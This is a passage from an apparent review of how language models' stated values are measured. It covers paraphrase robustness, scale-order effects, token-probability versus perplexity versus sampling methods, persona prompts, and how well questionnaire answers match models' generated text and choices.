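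Researchers have checked their paraphrases in several ways, some stronger than others. Du and colleagues first used a program to score how similar each paraphrase was to the original, and the average was 0.87. This is weak evidence that the meaning stayed the same, because a sentence and its negation share most of their words and can also score highly. Levy Yeyati and colleagues translated the questions into German and back, partly to limit their own influence on the wording, but this does not guarantee that the meaning stays the same.

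Reading the paraphrases is a better check. Moore and colleagues reviewed all their English paraphrases by hand and found only three, among 657 controversial cases, that subtly changed the meaning. One asked whether the government "should" provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, while its counterpart asked whether doing so was the government's "responsibility". A person could easily say yes to the first and no to the second. Rupprecht and colleagues also corrected their paraphrases by hand, but they acknowledge that some drift in meaning may remain and recommend using several independent raters. In one of their published examples, the synonym version of a question about family opens with "Crucial in life: Family", which could suggest an answer.

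The most direct way to check whether rewording changed the meaning is to have people answer both versions. Three undergraduates did this for Du and colleagues and made the same choice on 95% of the PVQ-40 comparisons. This is far above Mistral's 20.51%, so a general change of meaning is unlikely to explain that model's result. But three people are a very small sample, and they may have remembered their earlier answers. Interpreting the 95% also requires knowing how often people repeat their answers when they see the identical questionnaire twice. If that rate is also 95%, the result is no evidence that the paraphrases affected the undergraduates' choices.

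People react to wording even when the meaning is nearly the same, which is why survey organisations fix the exact text of their questions. A model therefore does not need to be perfectly stable for its profile to be as dependable as a person's. A fairer test would give the same pairs of wordings to people and models, record a single answer from each, and subtract the variation that each shows when the wording stays the same. Moore and colleagues came close to this design by giving all paraphrases of a question to the same participants (81 in total), but they compared human answers with model probabilities, so the result is inconclusive.

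## Experiments that keep the question and change the answer scale, the scoring or the context

Even when the text of every question stays the same, a model's stated values can change with the order of the answer options, whether the model replies with a number or in words, how the researcher scores the reply, and what else is in the prompt. Two studies that use identical questions can therefore report different value profiles.

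### The direction of the scale

The question "How important is religion in your life?" has four possible answers, from "very important" to "not at all important". A researcher can number them 1 to 4 in that order or in reverse. A respondent who finds religion very important should answer 1 on the first version and 4 on the second. A model that favours the number 1, or the first line of a list, would answer 1 both times, which means "very important" on the first version and "not at all important" on the second.

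Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on 180 four-step questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center polls. They put both versions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large at temperature zero. They rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and compared the change in each model's average answer with the standard deviation between 15 countries, which was 0.114, or about a third of a step. All five models' answers changed significantly when the presentation changed, often by more than that standard deviation.

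The published formula for effect size multiplies each version's mean by its share of the answers before subtracting. With equal numbers of answers, this gives half the difference between the means, so the true shifts could be twice as large as reported, although Khan and colleagues also describe the measure as a plain difference. Still, a shift of one standard deviation can be much smaller than the gap between two very different countries.

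Small models' answers can shift further. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, a 2026 study of models built on Phi-3-mini, reversing the scale moved the average answer to a question by about 0.20 on the same 0-to-1 scale. That would be one point on the six-point PVQ scale. Answer order also affects people's responses, but usually modestly.

The usual remedy is to reverse the scale in half of the runs, convert those answers back and average the two halves. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) includes templates for doing this with the PVQ-21 and PVQ-40. Averaging removes the bias from the mean, but it can create an opinion that the model never expressed. If a model always answers 1 on a four-step scale, its answers on the reversed scale convert to 4, and the average of 2.5 looks like a moderate view. Something similar may happen in practice, since *GYROval*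 (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which models' survey answers were close to random after adjustment for the order and labels of the options. Researchers should therefore report how far the two halves differ, as well as their average.

The effect of a pull towards one end of the answer scale on a value profile depends on the questionnaire. On every PVQ item, the same end of the scale indicates more of the value being measured, so centring removes a uniform pull. But the pull is unlikely to be uniform, because a model's answer shifts more easily on an item where it is nearly undecided than on one where it is certain. World Values Survey questions differ in which end of the scale indicates more of a value, so if a researcher combines them into value scores, the same pull can raise one score and lower another.

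### Numbers, words and neutral answers

Khan and colleagues also kept the numbered options fixed and asked for either the number ("2") or the exact text ("Rather important"). The difference could matter because a model writes one token at a time. A model asked for the number chooses between four digits, but one asked for the text may choose the negative half of the scale before it chooses a specific answer, because two of the four answers begin with "Not".

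A separate experiment measured hiring preferences rather than questionnaire answers. The same models judged job applicants' cover letters, each rewritten to express a cultural trait such as individualism. Changing the rating scale from four steps to five or six had small effects, between 0.03 and 0.09 depending on the trait. Asking for a short explanation had effects between 0.02 and 0.77. The two ranges come from different formulas, so they are only roughly comparable, but asking for an explanation can clearly change the models' judgments.

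Whether a model appears to have a preference can depend on whether the scale has a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices between two outcomes and reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently across countries. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, for every pair of 11 countries and in both orders. On a four-step scale without a midpoint, some countries scored higher than others. On a five-step scale that included "no preference", the model chose that option every time.

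Khan and colleagues conclude that the format largely creates such preferences. Alternatively, the model may have a weak leaning that shows only when it cannot choose the socially approved neutral answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The PVQ has six answer options and no midpoint, so a model with no inclination either way must still choose between "somewhat like me" and "a little like me", and part of its profile may come from how it makes that choice.

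Ranking has the same problem in a stronger form, because it forces a model to order statements even when it has no preference between them. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* had 12 models rank 140 moral statements instead of rating them, which prevented the models from endorsing everything.

### Three ways to read an answer

The researcher must also convert the model's output into a distribution over the answer options. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares the three common methods.

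The first is to look at the probabilities of the option tokens, such as "A" or "B", immediately after the question, and rescale them so that they add up to 1. The second uses the perplexity of the complete answer, such as "A. Agree". Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model. For an answer whose n tokens have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A lower perplexity means a more expected answer, so the researcher takes 1/perplexity for each option and rescales these numbers to add up to 1. In the third method, the model writes several replies and the researcher counts how often it chooses each option. Shen and colleagues divide the count for a reply without a valid choice equally among the options.

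In this invented example, the three methods disagree. To keep the arithmetic simple, each answer consists of two parts, a letter and its text.

| | A. Agree | B. Unsure | C. Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the letter | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Probability of the text after the letter | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 1/perplexity | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Clear choices in ten written replies | 2 | 1 | 4 |
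| **Result from option token** | **50%** | 30% | 20% |
| **Result from perplexity** | 33% | **50%** | 17% |
| **Result from written replies** | 30% | 20% | **50%** |

The three letters have a combined probability of only 0.40. In the other 60% of cases the model starts with something else, such as "I", and the first method ignores whatever follows. Six of the ten replies in this example start that way. Three of them end in C, and three are refusals, which add one vote to each option. Depending on the method, a researcher could report that the model agrees, is unsure or disagrees, without making an arithmetic error.

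Shen and colleagues applied all three methods to 206 World Values Survey questions and ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used a plain prompt, one that began the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and one that included a solved example about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the letters attached to the answers and, separately, replaced the letters with numbers. For each change they measured how often the most probable answer changed (the mismatch rate) and how much the whole distribution shifted.

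No method was stable under all these changes. Perplexity was the most stable on average, while neither option tokens nor written replies consistently came second. Larger models were more stable under every method. Models that were sensitive to the prompt also tended to be sensitive to the options. With written replies, the correlation between the two mismatch rates was 0.93.

Part of perplexity's advantage may come from how it is calculated, which flattens the distribution over answers. In the example, the complete answers B and C have probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, a ratio of nine to one, but their values of 1/perplexity have a ratio of only three to one. Longer answers shrink the differences further. Flatter distributions tend to look more stable because they can change less. Consistent with this, the distribution moved least under perplexity for every model, but the mismatch rate was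 better only for Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. Flattening alone would not improve the mismatch rate.

Technical details can matter as much as the choice of method. Language models treat "A" and "A" with a preceding space as different tokens, and some models put most of their probability on the second. In some cases, reading the probability of the wrong token changed the most probable answer on more than half of the questions. Written replies avoid this problem but can miss less likely answers. Shen and colleagues calculate that, at a temperature of 0.7, an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of not appearing in any of five replies.

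### One answer or many

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He varied two further choices. The models either gave only a number or wrote a step-by-step justification first, and he recorded either the answer from greedy decoding (equivalent to temperature zero) or a set of answers drawn at random at a temperature of 0.7.

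He then rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and calculated their mean squared difference from the average answers of people in several countries, with 0 being a perfect match. The table shows the results for the United States.

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Justification first, greedy | Justification first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
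| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Between human populations, the same measure ranged from 0.009 (United States and United Kingdom) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). With justifications and sampling, Mistral was therefore about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other. On the same questions, still with justifications but with greedy decoding, it was further from Americans than Iranians are.

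Greedy decoding may look worse partly because it gives a single whole-number answer. If the average human answer lies halfway between two steps of a four-step scale, a whole-number answer must miss it by at least a sixth of the scale, which is a squared difference of 0.028. An average over many samples can fall between the steps. This minimum error is much lower on ten-step questions and is too small to explain Mistral's 0.188.

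Libovický recommends asking for a justification and drawing at least 100 samples, because this is closer to how people use chatbots and gives stable estimates. He also found that this setup agreed best with human surveys, but that agreement is not evidence that the method measures the model's own values more accurately.

### Means, rankings and correlations under different personas

When researchers vary the context, "stable" can refer to at least three things: the mean score for each value, the ranking of the values, or the correlations between values across many runs, such as whether runs with a high achievement score also tend to have a high power score. The ranking can stay the same while all the means rise, and it can stay the same on average while the correlations change.

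Rozen and colleagues examined the ranking and the correlations. Besides the plain instructions for the PVQ-RR, they used four prompts that asked the model to answer as a specific kind of person: someone with a given age, gender, occupation and hobby; a short persona written by the model; someone with a given name; or someone who holds a stated value. They call the last prompt a "Value Anchor". One anchor describes a person who values "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution". The anchors came from a different questionnaire, so they did not simply repeat the PVQ-RR items. The researchers ran each prompt 300 times per model and temperature setting.

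The average ranking of the 19 values was often close to the human one, with a rank correlation above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt. But GPT-4's correlation was very low under the plain instructions. With the Value Anchor, GPT-4 ranked power through dominance last, much as people do.

To compare the correlations, the researchers drew the 19 values as points on a map, with strongly correlated values close together. People's answers give roughly the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts. The researchers then rotated each model's map to fit the human one and added up the squared distances between matching points. The table shows the results at a temperature of 0.7, and lower numbers mean a closer match.

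| Model | Plain | Value Anchor | Demographic | Persona | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The Value Anchor works because naming one value also raises the models' scores for neighbouring values on the circle and lowers their scores for opposite values. The models have evidently learned which values tend to go together in people. But the researchers supplied the differences between the simulated people. With the plain instructions, the runs differ only by chance and in the gender of the portraits, so the poor match is unsurprising because there is little meaningful variation to correlate. Rozen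 and colleagues conclude that a model can simulate a population of people with coherent values, but that researchers cannot treat it as one individual with coherent values of its own.

Libovický's results also show that a model's average answers can be close to a population's even when the correlations between its answers are not. He treated each sampled conversation as one respondent and compared the correlations between answers with those in national surveys. On his measure, human populations differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral with justifications and sampling, which had the best average agreement with Americans, differed from them by 1.62, mainly because its answers were too strongly correlated. Each conversation contained the whole questionnaire, so some of the excess correlation could come from the models matching new answers to earlier ones.

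### A concentrated core in 625 contexts

The largest of these studies, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), claims that models' stated values are stable but also presents evidence that they shift. It gave 242 World Values Survey questions to 106 models, 83 of them open-weight. It placed each question in 625 contexts that described the respondent's situation, combining five levels of each of four factors: economic circumstances, social norms, risk to the community, and social hierarchy.

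For each question, the researchers decided which of Schwartz's ten values an answer counted for or against. They then calculated the expected answer from the model's probabilities and added up the contributions to each value. This gave each model a profile of ten scores in each context, and the researchers compared these profiles with those of about 95,000 survey respondents.

The "core" in this study is the centre of a model's profiles across contexts. Any set of profiles has a centre, so the evidence for a stable core is how tightly the profiles cluster around it. In a representative group of 21 models, 11 varied less than the least varied national population. Most models' distributions were also further from the closest country's than any two countries' were from each other. About 92% of the squared distance came from differences in the position of the centre rather than in the spread.

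However, the comparison of spreads makes the models' profiles look more tightly clustered relative to the human ones. A human profile comes from one person's single answers, which contain chance variation, whereas a model's profile comes from expected answers, which average much of this variation away. National samples also contain many people, while each set of model profiles represents one model in different situations. The clustering also varied between models, with a reported dispersion of 0.065 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6.

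Although the profiles varied little overall, the contexts shifted them systematically. Social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values and hierarchy affected six. The mean scores for power, stimulation and hedonism moved much more than those for universalism and benevolence. When the models reasoned before answering, their sensitivity to economic circumstances, norms and hierarchy fell by 10 to 14%, but their sensitivity to risk rose by 13%.

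These scores may not measure Schwartz's values. In Zhang and colleagues' global human profile, power ranks second of the ten values, but on Schwartz's own questionnaire people in most cultures rank it near the bottom. The conversion from survey questions probably explains much of this difference. It may also help explain why stimulation was the highest value for most of the GPT models in the study, whereas benevolence ranked at or near the top for GPT-4 when Rozen and colleagues gave it the PVQ-RR with Value Anchors. The study is better evidence of how context affects survey attitudes than of how stable a PVQ profile is.

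### Contexts meant to change the ranking

Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, tried to change how eight models from three families ranked values. They used six methods: direct instructions, scoring rubrics, examples, scenarios, persuasion and personas. Scenarios were the most effective. Large models' rankings were much easier to influence than small models' rankings, and they conclude that value rankings are not stable.

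The two studies changed different things, which may explain why this result appears to contradict Shen and colleagues' finding that larger models are more stable. Reversing the option letters gives a model no reason to change its answer, while an instruction to put another value first does. A more capable model could be better both at ignoring irrelevant formatting and at following relevant instructions. When Shen and colleagues added a respondent's country to the prompt, the models' answers generally moved closer to those of people in that country. The size of this improvement did not simply follow the models' sensitivity to formatting, which gives some support for treating the two abilities as separate.

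Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which values a prompt could shift in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and which would need further training. On a second dataset, 14 of their 20 predictions were correct. But a prompt alone was enough in 17 of the 20 cases, so they would have been right more often by predicting that outcome every time. Tradition was the only value that resisted prompting in both models.

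People also adapt their answers to a role, so a fair comparison needs a human baseline. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), models played fixed characters while the topic of conversation changed. The paper compares the stability of their values with that of young people whose values researchers had measured years apart. One group was 20 years old at the start and took part for eight years, and the other was 10 and took part for two. Some models' value profiles were less stable than the young people's, even though the comparison should have favoured the models, because growing up is a much larger change than a new topic.

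## Comparisons of questionnaire answers with what models write and choose

A value profile can stay the same under every wording and still describe only how a model answers questionnaires. A model that has learned in training to call helping others very important and wealth unimportant would rate benevolence portraits 6 and power portraits 1 however they were phrased. But its advice to someone deciding whether to lend money to a friend might depend on something else, such as the advice people usually give in its training data. Rewording the items cannot reveal this difference, because a good paraphrase keeps an item's meaning, including any clue to the value it measures.

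### Item transparency

An item is transparent if a respondent can tell from its text which value it measures. For example, the portrait "It is important to her to have a good time" is clearly about pleasure. A model that recognises the value and has learned one answer for it will rate all the items for that value alike. Its answers will look internally consistent, even if it has no general tendency to favour that value.

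This argument does not show that the answers are misleading, since people also recognise what many items measure and can still answer truthfully, for example when a question is about security. But the model's consistency is not evidence of a disposition, because recognition alone would also produce it. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to observe the model where the value is harder to recognise.

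*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares two value profiles for each of eight open-weight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. The first profile comes from the model's answers to the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21. The second comes from the probabilities the model assigned to prepared responses to realistic questions.

### How Value Portrait links responses to values

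The prepared responses come from the dataset in *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Researchers usually label a text by asking readers, or another model, which value it expresses. Han and colleagues tested such labels by asking people how similar each text was to their own thoughts, then comparing the ratings with the same people's questionnaire scores. In samples from two existing datasets, only 5% and 10% of the texts matched their original labels.

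For their own dataset, they collected 104 questions from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five different responses to each, making 520. Of the 681 participants, about 46 rated each response for similarity to their own thoughts on the PVQ's six-point scale. Participants also completed the PVQ-21. A response received a tag for security, for example, if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with participants' security scores.

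This method links the tags to the values people report, but some tags are probably due to chance. With 46 raters, a response unrelated to a value would reach a correlation of 0.3 by chance about 2% of the time. The 520 responses and ten values make 5,200 pairs, so chance alone could produce about 110 tags, compared with the 286 used in the study of eight models.

### Profiles from generation probabilities

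The score for a value v is a double average:

score(v) = average over scenarios of [average log P(response | scenario) for responses tagged with v]

P is the probability that the model would write exactly that response, so a less negative score means the text is more likely. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, scored −161.8 for benevolence and −204.9 for hedonism.

The table shows rank correlations between the resulting orders of the ten values. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last column uses the average log-probability per token, which adjusts for response length.

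| Model | PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | PVQ-40 and generation | PVQ-40 and generation, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 | 0.10 | −0.36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.81 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.45 | −0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.85 | −0.08 | −0.58 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
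| Average | 0.74 | 0.31 | −0.04 |

The two questionnaires agree with each other much better than either agrees with the generation profile (average agreement between the PVQ-21 and the generation profile is 0.28). In all eight models, hedonism ranked lower and power higher in the generation profile than on the PVQ-40, but most other differences varied from model to model.

Length matters because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If each token contributes −1, a response of 160 tokens scores −160 and one of 200 tokens scores −200, regardless of how well each suits the model. Under both scoring rules, the questionnaires agree better with each other than with the generation profile, but the generation profile depends on the rule. For Qwen 2.5 7B, its correlation with the PVQ-40 changes from 0.45 under one rule to −0.27 under the other.

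The researchers also calculated how much of the variation between individual items the value labels explain. For the PVQ-40, the labels explained 53% on average, compared with 23% when they were shuffled. For the generation scores, the result did not differ significantly from that for shuffled labels in any of the eight models. Two responses tagged with benevolence were hardly more alike in probability than two with different tags.

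This supports the claim that models are less consistent in what they write than in how they answer questionnaires, but it also weakens the comparison of rankings. If the labels explain almost nothing, the order of the ten values in the generation profile may be mostly noise, and a noisy ranking is unlikely to agree closely with any other. Either the models' writing is not organised by Schwartz's values, or the scores are too crude to show that it is.

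Human ratings of the same responses give some support to the first explanation. Tags derived from half of the raters explained 8.4% of the variation in the other half's ratings, compared with 2.3% expected by chance, so the responses carry some information about values. But this information could be harder to detect in the models, because log-probabilities depend mechanically on the length of a response and the predictability of its topic, while people's ratings don't.

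The prepared responses also have to resemble something the model might write. To check this, the researchers took the five prepared responses to each question and ten that the model had written, and ranked all 15 by their probability under the model. For the two GPT-OSS models, a prepared response usually ranked first. For the two Gemma models, the best prepared response had a median rank of 11, behind all ten of the model's own. The Gemma models' generation profiles are therefore based mostly on comparisons between texts that these models would be unlikely to produce.

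### Tests of whether models recognise the items

To measure transparency, the researchers asked seven of the models whether each item measured each value or personality trait. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true matches found, and has a maximum of 1. The average F1 was 0.69 for the PVQ-40, 0.72 for the PVQ-21 and 0.09 for Value Portrait. Value Portrait's score may be low partly because its tags rest on statistical patterns that a human reader might not see in the text either.

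They then rewrote the PVQ-40 and a 44-item personality questionnaire to make the cues less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

| | PVQ-40, original | PVQ-40, rewritten | Personality, original | Personality, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition (F1) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Variation explained by labels | 53% | 43% | 49% | 24% |

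Consistency fell sharply in all eight models for personality but fell in only five for values, where the average drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). However, the models could still recognise most of the rewritten value items, so this was a weak test for the PVQ. The rewriting may also have made the items less precise. For example, someone who keeps a conversation going might be talkative, polite or lonely, so people might also answer such items less consistently.

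In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the labels explained 42% of the variation on the original PVQ-40 items before tuning and 61% after. On the rewritten items, they explained 45% both before and after. Tuning seems to strengthen a model's response to a value it can easily recognise, although four pairs are too few to establish this.

However, transparency probably does not explain the whole profile. When Han and colleagues asked 44 models to rate how similar the Value Portrait responses were to their own thoughts, the models generally favoured benevolence, security and self-direction over tradition, power and achievement. This resembles a typical PVQ profile, even though models can rarely tell which value these responses measure. Asking a model to describe itself may therefore affect its answers even when the item does not make the value obvious.

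### Personas change the questionnaire profile more predictably

The study of eight models also tested demographic personas on seven of them, using system prompts that told the model to answer as, for example, an elderly or right-wing person. The researchers compared the resulting change in each model's profile with differences between the corresponding groups in the European Social Survey. In the table, +1 means the ten values moved in the same pattern as in people, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the opposite pattern.

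| Persona | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21 | Generation probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | +0.68 | +0.42 | −0.59 |
| Female | +0.06 | +0.13 | +0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | +0.95 | +0.60 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | +0.89 | +0.82 | +0.05 |
| Right-wing | +0.70 | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | +0.86 | +0.78 | +0.65 |
| Below university | +0.53 | +0.71 | −0.40 |
| University or above | +0.10 | −0.42 | +0.35 |
| Mean | +0.60 | +0.47 | −0.03 |

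The signs in the last column suggest one possible explanation, that the models react more to being given a persona than to which persona it is. If men and women differ from the average in opposite ways, scores of −0.59 and +0.62 mean that both personas moved the generation profile in roughly the same direction. The same applies to the political personas.

The questionnaires also exaggerated the differences between groups. Relative to the spread of the ten values, the average change was 0.67 on the PVQ-40 and 0.71 on the PVQ-21, compared with 0.20 in people. A researcher using only questionnaires could conclude that these models simulate demographic groups well but somewhat overstate their differences. The probabilities of the models' responses show no sign of this ability.

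### Short choices and long arguments

Scoring prepared responses does not show what models write freely. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2026) compared short and long answers from base and tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered 1,360 everyday dilemmas from the DailyDilemmas dataset, which links each possible action to some of 301 values. The short answers were choices between two actions, so the comparison did not include questionnaire items.

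In one dilemma, Emma has to decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosure is linked to honesty and courage, among other values, and silence to privacy and independence. Nair and Wang estimated preferences from such choices with TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games. If a model chooses disclosure, the values linked to it count as the winning team, so their ratings rise and those of the values linked to silence fall. After many dilemmas, a value has a high rating if it was often on the winning side alongside different values.

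For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those for their preferred values. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument. A value that first appeared in the second of ten arguments had a position of 0.2. Each value's preference score was its average position across dilemmas, with the sign reversed so that earlier values scored higher.

The short-answer and long-answer scores were weakly correlated. Tuned models were generally modestly more consistent than base models. Long-answer scores from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with scores from five, so even a model's long answers do not give a single set of preferences.

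Some of this inconsistency must come from the measurements. Many of the 301 values are close in meaning, and GPT-4o assigned them by reading the text, a method that Han and colleagues found unreliable. The position score is also accurate only if the models followed the instruction to put preferred values first. Nair and Wang estimated part of the noise by generating ten long responses to each prompt at temperature 0.9. One of the five models, OLMo 7B, was inconsistent even across these repetitions, so the weak correlation between its short and long answers is weak evidence about the effect of length.

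### Stated values and everyday decisions

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared PVQ-40 answers directly with choices. They collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice and had GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 write one action for each of Schwartz's ten values. From these they made 15,000 questions with four options each. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered these questions and the PVQ-40. So did 47 people in the United States, who each answered just over 100 of the questions.

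The share of choices that went to each value gave a second profile. Its correlation with the PVQ-40 profile was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. With only ten values in a profile, this difference is too small to show that models have a larger gap between stated values and choices than people do.

The models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. The average human profile also correlated at 0.99 with the models' average. Individual people differed widely, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98, but their profiles contain more chance variation because people answered far fewer questions than the models did.

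Such close agreement suggests that the options largely determine the choices. In one published example, a separated mother objects that her son's father introduced the boy to his new partner without discussing it with her first. She can insist on being consulted about all future plans, propose a meeting to clarify their agreement, focus on her son's enjoyment of the day, or remind the father of family traditions. Most people would probably propose the meeting, whatever their values. If the actions written for power or tradition are often less sensible, even respondents who care about those values will tend to choose other actions.

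The PVQ-40 scores also varied more across five versions of the prompt, by an average of 9.3% of their mean, compared with 2.5% for the choices. At least two of the five PVQ prompts stated that the test measured Schwartz's values, which made it even more obvious than usual what the items measured. The change of answer format could also explain some of the gap.

For their main result, Huang and colleagues compare the order of the ten values across two tests, but this order depends on how attractive each test makes each value. Testing whether respondents with higher benevolence scores behave more benevolently than those with lower scores would be more informative, but their ten models differ too little to support such a test well.

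### Training a model on survey answers

Researchers can create these differences by changing the models. Nie, Mai and colleagues (*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, 2025, first titled *Survey-to-Behavior*) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B on survey answers. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's values and recorded how each model rated them from 1 to 6. For each value, they then trained a separate version of the model on these ratings, with the ratings for that value's statements lowered to 1 and the rest unchanged. They trained a control version the same way on the original ratings.

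Ratings of new statements about the target value fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, while ratings for other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6. The researchers then gave the models Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had labelled each post with a value and the verdicts expected from people who care more or less about that value. For example, refusing to lend money to a friend may seem right to someone who values security highly and wrong to someone who does not.

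The outcome measure, probability gain, is the increase in the probability of the expected "low-value" verdict, minus the increase for the "high-value" verdict, plus half the increase for the remaining verdict. Moving five percentage points from the high-value to the low-value verdict gives a gain of 10%. The table shows the gain over the control version for values with enough posts.

| Lowered value | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
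|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |

For five of the seven values, training moved the verdicts in the expected direction in all three models, although the training data contained only statements and ratings. In separate text-based games, models trained to rate achievement lower also scored fewer points. These results are evidence that models' questionnaire answers are connected to at least some of their other behavior.

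But lowering conformity changed the survey ratings without moving the verdicts as expected. Two sets of training statements about the same value can also have opposite effects on behaviour, depending on their wording. When Nie and colleagues rewrote the conformity statements to describe actions instead of restraint, the gain became positive in all three models. When they made the universalism statements less active, Qwen's gain fell from 14.6% to −11.8%.

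### Values induced by a prompt

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, instead used prompts to create differences in values. They told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values something, such as power, and repeated each prompt 100 times. They added unprompted runs to represent people without a dominant value. They correlated PVQ-40 scores with answers to five other tests and compared the pattern of correlations with published results from people.

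In people, for instance, benevolence might correlate with helping others and power might not. If a model's correlations follow the same pattern, they will correlate strongly with the human ones. Averaged over the seven models, this agreement was 0.78 for a game about money and charity, 0.73 for everyday behaviour, 0.64 for personality, 0.45 for choosing charitable causes and 0.39 for prosocial tendencies. It measures only similarity of pattern, so a model could score well even if all its correlations were much stronger than in people.

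The "behaviours" in this study are mostly self-reports, and the money game is hypothetical. The results are therefore compatible with the persona experiment, in which questionnaire answers changed in human-like ways but generation probabilities did not. Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about the models' internal psychological states.

### Moving answers and behaviour together

In both lines of work, the researcher introduces something that changes both the answers and the behaviour. An actor told to play a miser will give miserly answers to a questionnaire and refuse to lend money on stage. This match shows that the actor understands misers, but not whether the actor's own answers predict how generous they are at home. The same objection applies to prompting a model, especially because a prompted value may rely on different mechanisms from the model's ordinary answers.

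The training experiment is harder to dismiss, because the models were not assigned a role when they judged the posts. The ratings and the verdicts must have something in common for training on one to affect the other. But the training may have created or strengthened that link, so the experiment shows that answers and behaviour can change together, not that the original answers reflected a disposition.

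A better test would use differences that arise without anyone targeting a value. Ordinary instruction tuning comes close to producing such differences. In the four pairs of base and tuned models described above, prosocial questionnaire scores rose after tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the corresponding generation scores rose in only seven. Across all ten values, changes in questionnaire scores and generation scores were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of −0.10 on the scale used for the personas. The changes in the generation profiles were similar from pair to pair (0.78), which suggests that tuning affected them systematically. Some of that effect could be a changed preference for longer or shorter responses.

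## Experiments that switch neurons off

A researcher could test directly whether a few neurons store a stated value by giving a model the PVQ, switching off the neurons thought to carry benevolence, and giving it the PVQ again. If those neurons were necessary only for benevolence, the raw benevolence answers would change and answers for the other nine values would stay roughly the same. Switching off an equal number of random neurons would have little effect. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this design by scoring PVQ-40 answers after manipulating neurons. Most ablation studies measure something else, such as support for an action in a dilemma, knowledge of what other people answer, or the completion of a short sentence.

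### Dilemmas about twelve Chinese social values

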